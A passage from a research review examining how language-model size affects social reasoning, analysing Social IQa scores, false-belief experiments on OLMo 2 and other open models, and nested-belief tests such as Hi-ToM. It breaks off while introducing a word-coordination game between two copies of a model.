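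This objection is strongest for Llama 2 and Qwen2, whose smallest models here still have trouble answering by letter. Llama 2 7B scores 70.6% on easy science questions in multiple-choice format but 84.0% in completion format. The objection is weaker for Llama 3, because the 8B model already scores 92.4% on those questions when answering by letter. Matching answers to letters can't be holding it back much, so the larger Llama 3 model's extra 8.7 points on Social IQa probably come from choosing better answers.

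### Questions with disputable answers

No scoring method can fix a question whose official answer is wrong. Everyday social questions are especially prone to wrong official answers because several reactions to an event can be reasonable. Sap and colleagues set the official answers by majority vote among five workers and dropped questions without a majority, but a majority can still choose a poor answer.

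Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, checked 125 questions from the development set. They showed people one option at a time and asked how plausible it was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Five people rated each option, and nobody rated more than one option for the same question, so raters couldn't just pick the least bad one. The researchers compared the option with the highest average rating with the official answer.

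The answer raters scored highest differed from the official answer on 28 questions, or 22.4%. One asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. Another asks what Skylar needs to do before going back to check the stove. The options are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good", none of which makes sense.

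The true share of faulty questions is probably lower than 22.4%. With only five ratings per option, chance could have affected the results, especially when two options were nearly equal. The sample is also small, so the share could be anywhere from about 15% to 30%. When the researchers showed a separate group the whole question with all its options, the majority agreed with the official answer more than 87% of the time. But when the researchers inspected the 28 questions counted as faulty, most were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question, while most of the 28 other questions used for comparison had no obvious problem.

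Nine language models also did much worse on the suspect questions. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, followed by the full question with its options. The models' average agreement with the official answers was 53.8% on the suspect questions and 84.1% on the rest, compared with 71.2% and 94.4% for people.

| Model | Suspect questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.8 | 67.4 | 64.3 |
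| Llama 2 13B | 42.3 | 75.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| Yi 6B | 50.0 | 84.3 | 76.5 |
| Yi 9B | 73.1 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Yi 34B | 61.5 | 94.4 | 87.0 |

Llama 2 improves by 20.2 points from 7B to 70B on the questions without obvious faults, but by only 3.9 on the suspect ones. The percentages imply that the models answered 26 suspect questions, so 3.9 points is one question. Yi 9B and 34B tie overall, although 34B does better on the questions without obvious faults and matches the human score there. Faulty questions therefore dilute the effect of size and can hide it entirely between two strong models. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but Llama 2's overall gain of 16.6 points, with a margin of about 11, is still well above the 2.4 points in Meta's table.

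### The highest attainable score

A model that answered all the sound questions correctly and matched the nine models' average of 53.8% on the suspect ones would score 0.776 × 100 + 0.224 × 53.8, or about 90%. This is roughly the best score a model could reach without learning the quirks of the official answers. The two measured human scores on development questions, 86.9% from Sap and colleagues and 89.1% from Palta and colleagues, are close to this, so a realistic ceiling is in the high 80s. A model could score higher if it had trained on Social IQa's own training questions and picked up the habits of the people who wrote them.

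Qwen2.5 72B scores 82.2% in the *OLMES* results, so faulty questions can't explain why developers' scores stalled in the low 50s. If those scores were near a ceiling, the ceiling came from testing in completion format without worked examples.

A ceiling in the high 80s also changes the comparison with knowledge. With effective ceilings of 86.9% on Social IQa and 91.8% on MMLU, Llama 3's log-odds gain from 8B to 70B is 0.95 for social reasoning and 1.02 for knowledge. Gemma 2's gains from 2B to 9B are 1.02 and 1.07. These differences are too small to be meaningful.

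Changing the format of Social IQa brings its gains up to those of a knowledge test, but they remain smaller than the gains on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The developers' GSM8K scores imply gains of 1.35 for the same Llama 3 models and 1.96 for the same Gemma 2 models. The test conditions differ, however, because GSM8K has no answer options to show or hide, and Gemma's developers let the models write out their working.

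### The 2021 forecast

Before multiple-choice format became common for base models, completion scores led some researchers to very pessimistic predictions. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher and five smaller models that DeepMind had trained on the same dataset. They also added an "answer-only" control, which earlier studies of large models had lacked. In this test, the model is given neither the story nor the question, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Any score above chance must come from patterns in the options themselves.

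| Parameters | Social IQa, answer only | Social IQa, no worked examples | Social IQa, 64 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.9 |
| 117 million | 36.1 | 43.7 | 42.2 |
| 417 million | 36.0 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 35.8 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| 7.1 billion | 36.9 | 48.1 | 54.2 |
| 280 billion | 36.3 | 50.2 | 57.5 |

On Social IQa, the answer-only score stayed within 4 points of chance at every model size, so the larger models' gains came from using the story and question. By contrast, the answer-only score on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a short passage, rose from 25.8% to 57.0%, so much of the apparent gain on that test came from better guessing from the answers alone.

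Social IQa scores without worked examples rose by only 8.2 points as parameters increased more than 6,000-fold. For the 7.1B model, the best and worst ways of presenting and scoring the questions differed by 4.6 points, more than the 3.3-point difference between the 1.4B and 280B models.

Li and colleagues then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters and extended it to the human score. They estimated that a model would need 1.4 trillion parameters to match the human score on HellaSwag, 102 trillion on PIQA, which tests practical physical knowledge, and more than 2,000 trillion on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. For Social IQa, where the human score is 84%, the estimate was more than a million trillion (10¹⁸).

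Such forecasts are very sensitive to the slope of the line. When the prompt contains no worked examples, the line fitted to the scores rises by about 2.1 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 84% at around 10²⁷ parameters. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, the slope is about 4.7 points and the line reaches 84% at around 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters, which is lower by ten orders of magnitude.

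Qwen2.5 72B reached or approached three of the four human scores with about a quarter of Gopher's parameters. In the *OLMES* results, it scores 97.5% on HellaSwag, above the human score of 95%, and 94.0% on PIQA, one point below the human score. Its 82.2% on Social IQa is within the margin of error of the human score of 84%. Only its WinoGrande score, 84.3%, is well below the human score, which is 94%. More recently, Lee and colleagues reported about 78.6% on Social IQa for the base version of Qwen3 8B, using no worked examples and whichever answer format gave the higher score.

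The forecast looks more reasonable if it applies only to the conditions that produced it. Extending the trend line for Social IQa without worked examples to 405 billion parameters gives a score of about 51%. Llama 3 405B, which had the benefit of three more years of progress in training, scored 53.7% in its developers' table. The mistake was to treat slow gains in completion format as evidence that larger models were learning little about people.

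### Comparing sizes fairly

A fair comparison of two model sizes should use a single answer format that both models can handle. *OLMES* tests every model in completion and multiple-choice formats and reports the better score, which is reasonable for ranking models but can exaggerate the effect of size. It reports 52.0% for Llama 3.2 1B in completion format and 71.4% for Llama 3.1 8B in multiple-choice format. The similar Llama 3 8B scores only 62.6% in completion format, so nearly half of that 19-point gap may come from the change of format.

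Researchers should also keep the number of worked examples the same, and ideally try several numbers. Lee and colleagues gave Llama models ten worked examples on MMLU in multiple-choice format. The 8B model's score rose from 64.7% to 66.9%, while the 1B model's fell from 42.3% to 32.3%. The examples widened the gap from 22 to 35 points.

Finally, researchers should repeat the test at every model size with the story and question hidden, and subtract that score from the full-test score. Gopher scored low with only the answers visible, but newer models might not. When Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million parameters, on Social IQa's training questions, it scored 45.5% on the options alone, 12 points above chance. Newer models' training text may have included similar questions, and larger models may have memorized them better. *OLMES* doesn't report answer-only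 scores, so it can't rule out that some of the multiple-choice gains from size come from learned patterns in the options.

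## False-belief experiments on open-weight families

Controlled false-belief experiments avoid some of Social IQa's problems. The stories leave little doubt about the right answer, and researchers can write each one in matched versions, so that a model following a fixed rule, such as always naming the last place mentioned, scores no better than guessing. Two teams published large experiments of this kind on open-weight models in early 2026. Both used passages that Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, which compared people with GPT-3.

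### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

In one of the 12 stories, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model should supply the next word, "garage".

Four features of each story vary, with two settings each:

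- David is away when Marta moves the wine (false belief), or he watches her move it before he goes out (true belief).
- The last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" (the explicit cue) or "David goes to get the wine from the" (the implicit cue).
- The first place the story mentions is the garage or the fridge.
- The last place it mentions is the garage or the fridge.

That makes 16 versions of each story and 192 passages altogether. Every passage mentions each place twice.

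To score a passage, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places as the next word:

log-odds = log [p(start) / p(end)]

The start is where David put the wine (the garage), and the end is where it is now (the fridge). If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A positive logarithm counts as the answer "garage", which is right in a false-belief version and wrong in a true-belief one. Accuracy is the share of the 192 passages that the model gets right, and guessing scores 50%.

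Accuracy doesn't measure how large the log-odds are, so researchers also test for sensitivity, meaning that a model's log-odds are reliably higher when David has a false belief than when he has a true one. A sensitive model can still have low accuracy. For example, if its log-odds were always about 3 in false-belief passages and about 1 in true-belief passages, it would answer "garage" every time and score 50%, even though David's absence affected its predictions.

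The 613 people whose responses Trott and colleagues kept scored 82.7%. The researchers had paid 1,156 online workers to read one passage each, but excluded the rest, mainly because many could not say where the object had been at the start and end of the story. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. The 82.7% figure is probably the better guide to what attentive adults can do.

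### Accuracy and size across 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and a partly different team tested 41 open-weight models on the same passages. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model scored 74.4%, almost the same as GPT-3. Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew.

False-belief accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or 16 points after correction for guessing. In Meta's tables, a tenfold increase in the size of Llama 2 brought a corrected gain of 3.6 points on Social IQa and 31.5 on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the 8 points are an average across several families, but false-belief accuracy rose much more with size than Social IQa accuracy, which stays nearly flat in completion format. Larger models were also better at predicting individual people's answers, though no model fully accounted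 for people's sensitivity to what the character knew.

In an appendix, the team tested seven more models through a hosted service: base and instruct versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and the instruct version of Qwen2.5 72B. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, compared with about a third of the models in the main sample. Llama 3 70B Instruct was the most accurate, at 73.4%, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct the least, at 57.8%. None beat the best model in the main sample. OLMo 2 13B was among the top performers in that sample, so a well-trained 13B model can evidently do as well on this test as a 70B model from another family.

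Answer format matters much less here than on Social IQa. Average accuracy across 21 instruct models was 62.0% when the team turned the passages into questions ("Where does David think the wine is?"), compared with 59.4% when the models completed the sentence. The best models did not improve with the question format.

More surprisingly, neither instruction tuning nor the number of training tokens had a significant effect on accuracy. The result for tokens may be misleading. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested three sizes of OLMo 2 and four of Pythia, an older open family, on the same passages at many points during training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and stayed at chance at every size up to 12B. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion and was still close to chance.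 Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B, which had both the size and the data, improved, and they did so late in training. If more training data helps only models that are large enough to use it, an average over models of all sizes could easily miss the effect.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar delay. OLMo 2 7B had mastered most of a grammar test within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. If the Pythia models follow the same schedule, their training ended just as the ability might have begun to appear.

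### What the word "thinks" does

Models are more likely to answer "garage" when the passage ends with "David thinks" than when it ends with "David goes to get", whether or not he saw Marta move the wine. Trott and colleagues first noticed this bias in GPT-3. The 2026 team found it on average across their 41 models, and it was stronger in larger models.

People have the bias too, about as strongly as the typical model does. A likely reason is that speakers often say "thinks" when they doubt the belief, since otherwise they could say "knows" or simply state the fact. A model can pick up this association from text. However, what the character saw affects people's answers far more than it affects the models'.

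The bias distorts comparisons between model sizes. A model that favours the starting place more strongly than another will score higher on false-belief passages and lower on true-belief passages, even if it is no better at working out what David knows.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested false-belief and true-belief reasoning in 17 models from the OLMo, Gemma, Qwen, K2 and Llama families, with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. They used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much factors such as model size, type of training and wording changed the log-odds of a correct answer, with a range of plausible values for each estimate. Larger models generally did better. The clearest pattern was that base models did badly on false belief and well on true belief with the implicit cue, but improved on false belief and got worse on true belief when the wording used "thinks".

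To test whether the word itself caused this, the researchers ran a steering test on OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the cue and subtracted the model's internal activity at the end of the "goes to get" version from its activity at the end of the "thinks" version. They could then add this difference, a "think vector", to the model's activity while it read another passage, or subtract it. They built the vector for each story from the other 11 stories, so it couldn't carry information about the story under test.

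The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false belief and lowered it on true belief. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages did the opposite. Adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, which had been near the maximum. The test covered only one model and one pair of verbs, but it is good evidence that the mental-state verb makes the model more likely to answer with the starting place, regardless of what the character saw.

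### OLMo 2 from 1B to 32B

The effect on size comparisons is easiest to see in OLMo 2, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested at four sizes. The table gives their results, as percentages, for base models at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from mostly web text. Each condition has 48 passages, and the bottom row is the average of the four conditions.

| Condition | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
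|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| Average | 51.6 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues write at one point that stating the belief explicitly hurts false-belief reasoning, but their figures show that it helps at all four sizes. The written claim is probably a mistake, since the steering test and the crossover in the other models agree with the figures.

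Average accuracy across all four conditions rises by 15.6 points from 7B to 32B, about a quarter of the gain on the false-belief passages alone. Accuracy on those passages rises from 30% to 91%, but accuracy on the true-belief passages falls from 84% to 55%. Looking at only one type of passage would therefore either overstate the benefit of size or wrongly suggest that larger models understand people less well.

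Much of the change comes from a shift in which place the models tend to name. When the passage ends with "goes to get", the 7B model names the wine's real location almost every time, so it scores 100% on true belief and only 4.2% on false belief. When the passage ends with "thinks", the 13B model usually names the starting place, in 94% of false-belief passages and 81% of true-belief ones. Between these two sizes, accuracy on implicit false belief rises by 50 points and accuracy on explicit true belief falls by 50. Rivière and colleagues saw the same pattern late in the 13B model's pre-training, when its accuracy on explicit true belief suddenly dropped just as its accuracy on implicit false belief jumped.

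Averaging the conditions cancels any fixed preference for one place, because the preference raises the score on one kind of passage by as much as it lowers the score on the other. The average therefore reflects how well the model distinguishes the two kinds. The 32B model does this better than the smaller ones, especially without the word "thinks". When the passage ends with "goes to get", the 32B model names the starting place in 83% of false-belief passages and 25% of true-belief ones, a difference of 58 points. With "thinks", the difference is 33 points. For the 1B model, the differences are 2 and 4 points.

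Only the overall trend is reliable. If the 192 passages were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two sizes would be about 8 points, which is larger than the gain from 1B to 7B or from 7B to 13B. The true margin is wider because the passages come from only 12 stories.

### The same models on mathematics and knowledge

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports GSM8K and MMLU scores for the same four models at the end of pre-training, so all three abilities can be compared at the same stage. The stage matters because later mid-training raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 24.1% to 67.5%.

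| Size | False-belief average | GSM8K | MMLU | False-belief average, corrected for guessing | MMLU, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 51.6 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 7B | 57.3 | 24.1 | 59.8 | 14.6 | 46.4 |
| 13B | 64.1 | 37.3 | 63.4 | 28.2 | 51.2 |
| 32B | 72.9 | 56.2 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 63.9 |

GSM8K scores need no such correction.

From 7B to 32B, the corrected gains are 31 points on the false-belief passages, 32 in mathematics and 17 in knowledge. In log-odds, the gains are 1.6 for false belief, 1.4 for mathematics and 0.7 for knowledge. False belief improves more than knowledge on every measure used earlier for the developers' tables, but whether it improves more than mathematics depends on the measure.

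Correcting for guessing also doubles the margin of error on the false-belief gain, to at least 15 points either way, so the true gain could be as small as the knowledge gain or well above the mathematics gain. These models do not show the pattern in the developers' tables, where social reasoning barely moved while mathematics and knowledge rose steeply.

Starting from the 1B model changes the ranking and puts social reasoning last. The corrected gains from 1B to 32B are 43 points for false belief, 53 for mathematics and 61 for knowledge. But the 1B model's MMLU score is a poor measure of its knowledge. The model also scores near chance on ARC Challenge, as small base models often do when they have to answer by letter. In completion format, a 1B model that Walsh and colleagues trained on only 100 billion tokens scored about 35% on MMLU. Some of the steep rise in knowledge scores from 1B to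 7B therefore reflects learning to use lettered options. The mathematics score does not have this problem, so mathematics may gain more than false belief from 1B to 32B, although the 10-point difference is within the margin of error.

Before mid-training, the 7B model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens and the 32B on about 6 trillion. The extra data, and not only the extra parameters, may therefore account for part of all three gains, and it may not have helped all three equally.

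### Instruct and reasoning versions

Further training affects false-belief and true-belief passages differently, which an overall score can hide. Kouwenhoven and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. Both helped the smaller models on false-belief passages and made the least difference to the 32B model. On true-belief passages, they mostly had little effect, but the 32B model got markedly worse, as did the 1B model when the cue was implicit. Since this training helps small models most and lowers the largest one's accuracy on true-belief passages, the benefit from size should be smaller among the instruct versions than among the base models.

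Across the 17 models, instruction tuning reduced the weakness on implicit false belief. The coefficient was 0.37 (plausible range 0.02 to 0.72), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. Rivière and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 13B improved most in this condition but still had trouble with "thinks" in true-belief passages. A gain in one condition, with little change or a loss in others, may explain why the 41-model experiment found no significant overall effect.

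Reasoning training had the opposite effect. Its coefficient was −1.09 for implicit false belief, which cuts the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds, and −0.93 for true belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues concluded that this training makes models good at explicit false-belief questions but reduces their broader ability. Their scoring method weakens that conclusion because it uses the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out the steps they had learned to rely on. The result applies to their immediate predictions and may not hold for the answers they give in normal use.

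### Whether models have learned the story instead

Descriptions of the Sally-Anne test are all over the internet, so a model might have learned that when someone in a story moves an object, the expected answer is its original location. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports near-perfect scores for both people and models on a standard false-belief test, but cautions that simpler processes than belief tracking could explain the models' success. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) raises the same doubt about reasoning models' good results on Sally-Anne stories, since even its two modified stories kept the structure of the original.

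A model that passes a false-belief test can fail when the story changes slightly. In another classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original version but failed to recognise that the person with the transparent bag would know what was inside.

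The OLMo models almost certainly didn't memorise the answers to the test passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the instruction-tuning data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the exact text of all 192 passages and found no matches. In the index of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, they found seven links to the archive that holds the passages, but none of the saved pages contained the passages. The models could still have learned the general form of such stories, and the researchers suspect that the 32B model did.

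The true-belief passages help to separate these possibilities, because a model that always names the first place gets them wrong. OLMo 2 13B comes fairly close to always naming the first place when the passage contains "thinks". But that habit can't explain the 32B model's scores of 83% and 75% with the implicit cue, because the final sentence is the same in both kinds of passage. To get both right, the model must use the part of the story that says whether David watched.

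It could do that with a slightly better shortcut, such as naming the first place whenever somebody moves an object while another character is away. Rivière and colleagues tested for this by changing only the name in the last sentence, from David to Marta. Marta moved the wine herself, so she must know that it is in the fridge, but with "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B favored the garage. It also leaned towards the garage when David had a false belief, as though it had attributed his ignorance to Marta. The researchers did not test the 32B model, so it is unknown whether a larger model avoids the mistake.

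A model may fail in this way even if it can represent beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* also cites work that traced many errors on altered stories to a poor grasp of the physical situation, such as what one can see through a transparent bag. OLMo 2 13B has similar gaps. Rivière and colleagues found that it could usually say where the object was at the beginning and end of a story and who had moved it, but not who had put it in its original location, tending instead to name the character who moved it later. A model that confuses the characters will attribute beliefs to the wrong one, much as GPT-3 did on Social IQa.

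A different set of stimuli gives stronger evidence that models aren't following a learned Sally-Anne script. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses short passages in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. The model has to complete a sentence about what color Carol thinks the cup is. The order of the painters varies, so the model can't reliably answer correctly by naming the last color mentioned.

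Three models of about 3B failed this test and three 7B models passed it. Qwen2.5 3B answered 87% correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer accordingly in 99% of cases. Performance thus improved sharply with size on passages that don't follow the usual script. However, the researchers tested both sizes only in the Qwen family, and they caution that the improvement partly reflects how the prompt draws out the ability.

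They also examined the models' internal activity, using passages in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is red. One part of the activity held a color, and another selected whether the answer should follow Anna's belief or reality. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the part that selects the belief cut accuracy on questions about what Anna thinks from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. So even a 7B model has a mechanism for keeping a belief separate from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises similar research, which found that probes can recover both a character's belief and the true state from the activity of 7B models, and that these representations become more reliable with size and instruction tuning.

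A model that has the mechanism may not always use it. OLMo 2 7B named the wrong place in 46 of the 48 implicit false-belief passages, where the last sentence describes what the character does without mentioning a belief. Steele and colleagues found that models mostly answer with the true color when a sentence begins "The cup is", and "David goes to get the wine from the" may similarly lead a model to name the wine's true location. If so, part of OLMo 2's improvement between 7B and 32B is that it more readily considers a character's beliefs when the wording doesn't mention them.

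## Longer stories, nested beliefs and conversations

The wine passages are a few sentences long and test understanding of one character's belief. People often have to keep track of much more, such as what a colleague thinks the boss believes after a long series of events. Harder tests can show whether the benefit of size carries over to such situations, but few researchers have given one to several sizes of the same model.

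Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLMs’ Social Reasoning*, did so with instruct models from two families: Qwen2.5 at 7B, 32B and 72B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. They took their questions from three existing tests:

- Hi-ToM has stories of one, two or three chapters and questions of five orders, from the zeroth (where an object really is) to the fourth (such as where William thinks Charlotte thinks Logan thinks Evelyn thinks the melon is).
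- ToMi has short Sally-Anne stories with questions up to the second order.
- ExploreToM has questions of about the same depth as ToMi, but its characters also tell each other things and secretly watch one another.

The three lengths and five orders give 15 groups of Hi-ToM questions. Hou and colleagues combined the eight easiest groups with ToMi into a set they called relatively easy, and the other seven with ExploreToM into a difficult set. The table gives average scores as percentages.

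| Set | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 75 | 81 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Difficult | 40 | 52 | 54 | 48 | 55 | 54 |

Scores on easy social problems rise with each increase in model size. Scores on difficult ones rise from the smallest model to the middle one, but from the middle to the largest, Qwen gains only 2 points and Llama loses 1. Hou and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at easy social problems but that size has only a limited effect on difficult ones.

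### Whether the gains really stop

Only the step from the middle model to the largest suggests a plateau. Between the two smaller Llama models, the difficult score rose by 7 points and the easy score by only 5. Qwen's last step was also a smaller increase in model size, slightly more than double from 32B to 72B, compared with more than fourfold from 7B to 32B.

Every Hi-ToM score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions in each group. The reported averages make sense only if ExploreToM supplies about 70% of the difficult questions, so the plateau mainly reflects performance on ExploreToM. On that test, Qwen scored 45%, 55% and 55%, and Llama scored 53%, 57% and 58%. If there were about 330 ExploreToM questions, as the weighting implies, the margin of error on the difference between two sizes would be nearly 8 points, so a moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

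On the seven difficult Hi-ToM groups alone, Qwen's unweighted average rises from 29% at 7B to 43% at 32B and 51% at 72B, while Llama's rises from 35% to 50% and then falls to 46%. With about 140 questions, the margin of error on each difference is around 12 points, so neither Qwen's last rise nor Llama's fall is reliable.

Grouping all the Hi-ToM questions by order across sets uses more of the data. Each figure below is an average over the three story lengths and covers about 60 questions.

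| Order of question | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth (facts) | 73 | 97 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| First | 62 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 72 | 90 |
| Second | 42 | 50 | 70 | 52 | 67 | 52 |
| Third | 27 | 43 | 57 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| Fourth | 25 | 38 | 42 | 27 | 45 | 45 |
| All belief questions | 39 | 51 | 61 | 50 | 58 | 59 |

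The top row involves no theory of mind, so Qwen's 27-point gain there means that part of its improvement on the easy set came from following the story better.

The results don't suggest that size helps only with easy social problems, since the gains don't consistently shrink as the questions get deeper. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, scores rise by 13 points on first-order questions, 28 on second-order, 30 on third-order and 17 on fourth-order. Llama's largest gain, 18 points, is on fourth-order questions. These figures are noisy, with a margin of error of about 18 points on each.

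Across all the belief questions, the last increase in model size, to 72B, raises Qwen's score by another 10 points, slightly more than the 9-point margin of error. Llama's score rises by 1 point from 70B to 405B, although the larger model has almost six times as many parameters, so Llama may well plateau beyond 70B. Qwen's flat average comes from ExploreToM, and its nested-belief scores were probably still rising at 72B.

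### The same families in mathematics and knowledge

Hou and colleagues didn't test mathematics or knowledge, but Meta's own scores for the base versions of the same three sizes allow a rough comparison for Llama.

The social scores first need correcting for guessing, because random guesses would be right 50% of the time on ToMi but only about 7% of the time on Hi-ToM, where the prompt listed fifteen containers. The correction doubles the gains on ToMi. Qwen's rise from 60% to 80% becomes a rise from 20% to 60%, and Llama's rise from 65% to 77% becomes one from 30% to 54%.

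ExploreToM's scores are hard to interpret because its questions had no list of options. A model that could narrow the answer to two places would get about half the questions right by guessing. If many questions were like that, scores of 45% to 58% would show little ability at any model size. The table therefore leaves ExploreToM out. The table gives the change in log-odds per tenfold increase in parameters from the smallest model to the largest, the same measure as in the developers' tables.

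| Test | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1.77 | 0.59 |
| Hi-ToM belief questions | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| MMLU (base models) | – | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (base models) | – | 1.06 |

Llama's gain on ToMi is close to its gain in knowledge and a little over half its gain in mathematics. Its gain on nested beliefs is far smaller, and even the top of that gain's margin of error, about 0.47, is below the MMLU figure. The fifteen-option correction might be too weak, since a careful reader can rule out most of the containers, but assuming four plausible containers would raise Llama's nested-belief figure only to 0.32.

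Using base models for mathematics probably exaggerates the gap, because instruct models start closer to the ceiling on GSM8K. From 12B to 27B, Gemma 3's base models gain 11.6 points on that test, but its instruct models gain only 1.5. Instruct models have too little room left on GSM8K to gain 21 points, as Qwen did on the easy social questions.

Qwen's gains in social reasoning per tenfold increase in size are three to four times Llama's, mainly because its smallest model is weaker. Qwen2.5 7B got 39% of the nested-belief questions right and Llama 3.1 8B got 50%, but the largest models in the two families scored within 2 points of each other. A larger gain from scaling therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the largest model is especially good.

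### Written reasoning matters more than size

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek-V3, and the two are the same size. Hou and colleagues measured 79% for V3 and 93% for R1 on the easy set, and 58% and 81% on the difficult set. The 23-point difference on the difficult set is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest models in either Qwen or Llama. The difference on that set is 28 points between OpenAI's GPT-4o (57%) and its reasoning model o1 (85%), although OpenAI hasn't said whether those two are the same size.

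R1's advantage over V3 is greatest on the deepest questions, the fourth-order ones, where R1 averaged 88% and V3 averaged 43%. Hou and colleagues read R1's reasoning and found that it sometimes divided the story into numbered moments and worked through the chain of characters one at a time. This would help with nested beliefs, because a model that writes down what each character saw doesn't have to work out the whole chain at once. R1 also wasted a lot of text going back and forth between where the object was and where a character believed it was. In one three-chapter story with a fourth-order question, this led it to the wrong answer.

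The researchers describe these comparisons as "scaling reasoning tokens", but they never varied the amount of reasoning within a single model. R1 was trained differently from V3 and also produced longer reasoning, and either difference could account for part of the gain.

Their own training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,347 mathematics, coding and guessing-game problems with long worked solutions written by a Google Gemini model. None of the problems was about social reasoning. The resulting model, Logic-32B, scored 81% on the easy set, up from 75%, and 68% on the difficult set, up from 52%. It matched the ordinary 72B model on Hi-ToM's belief questions, at 61%, and beat it on ExploreToM, 74% to 55%. A small amount of training in careful reasoning thus raised scores at least as much as doubling the number of parameters.

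Hou and colleagues then showed Logic-32B its first answer and prompted it to consider the order of events and what each character believed. The scores rose to 88% and 77%. They attribute the gain to "cognitive thinking", but the model also got a second attempt at every question. A control in which the model was only asked to check its answer again would have shown how much the wording of the prompt contributed.

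The ordinary Qwen and Llama models may fall short on difficult questions partly because they reason too little before answering, and size alone doesn't correct that. The researchers trained only one size of model, so we can't tell whether size still matters once models reason at length.

### Choosing the same word as a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the story with a game for two copies of the same model, because a model may simply recognise a familiar type of story. Each copy has a profession and sees the same four words in random order. The copies win if they choose the same word, but they can't communicate. Economists call an answer that people converge on in this way a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. For example, strangers who had to meet in a city without arranging a place might all go to the main station.

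In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which relates to both.
- If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor should realise this.
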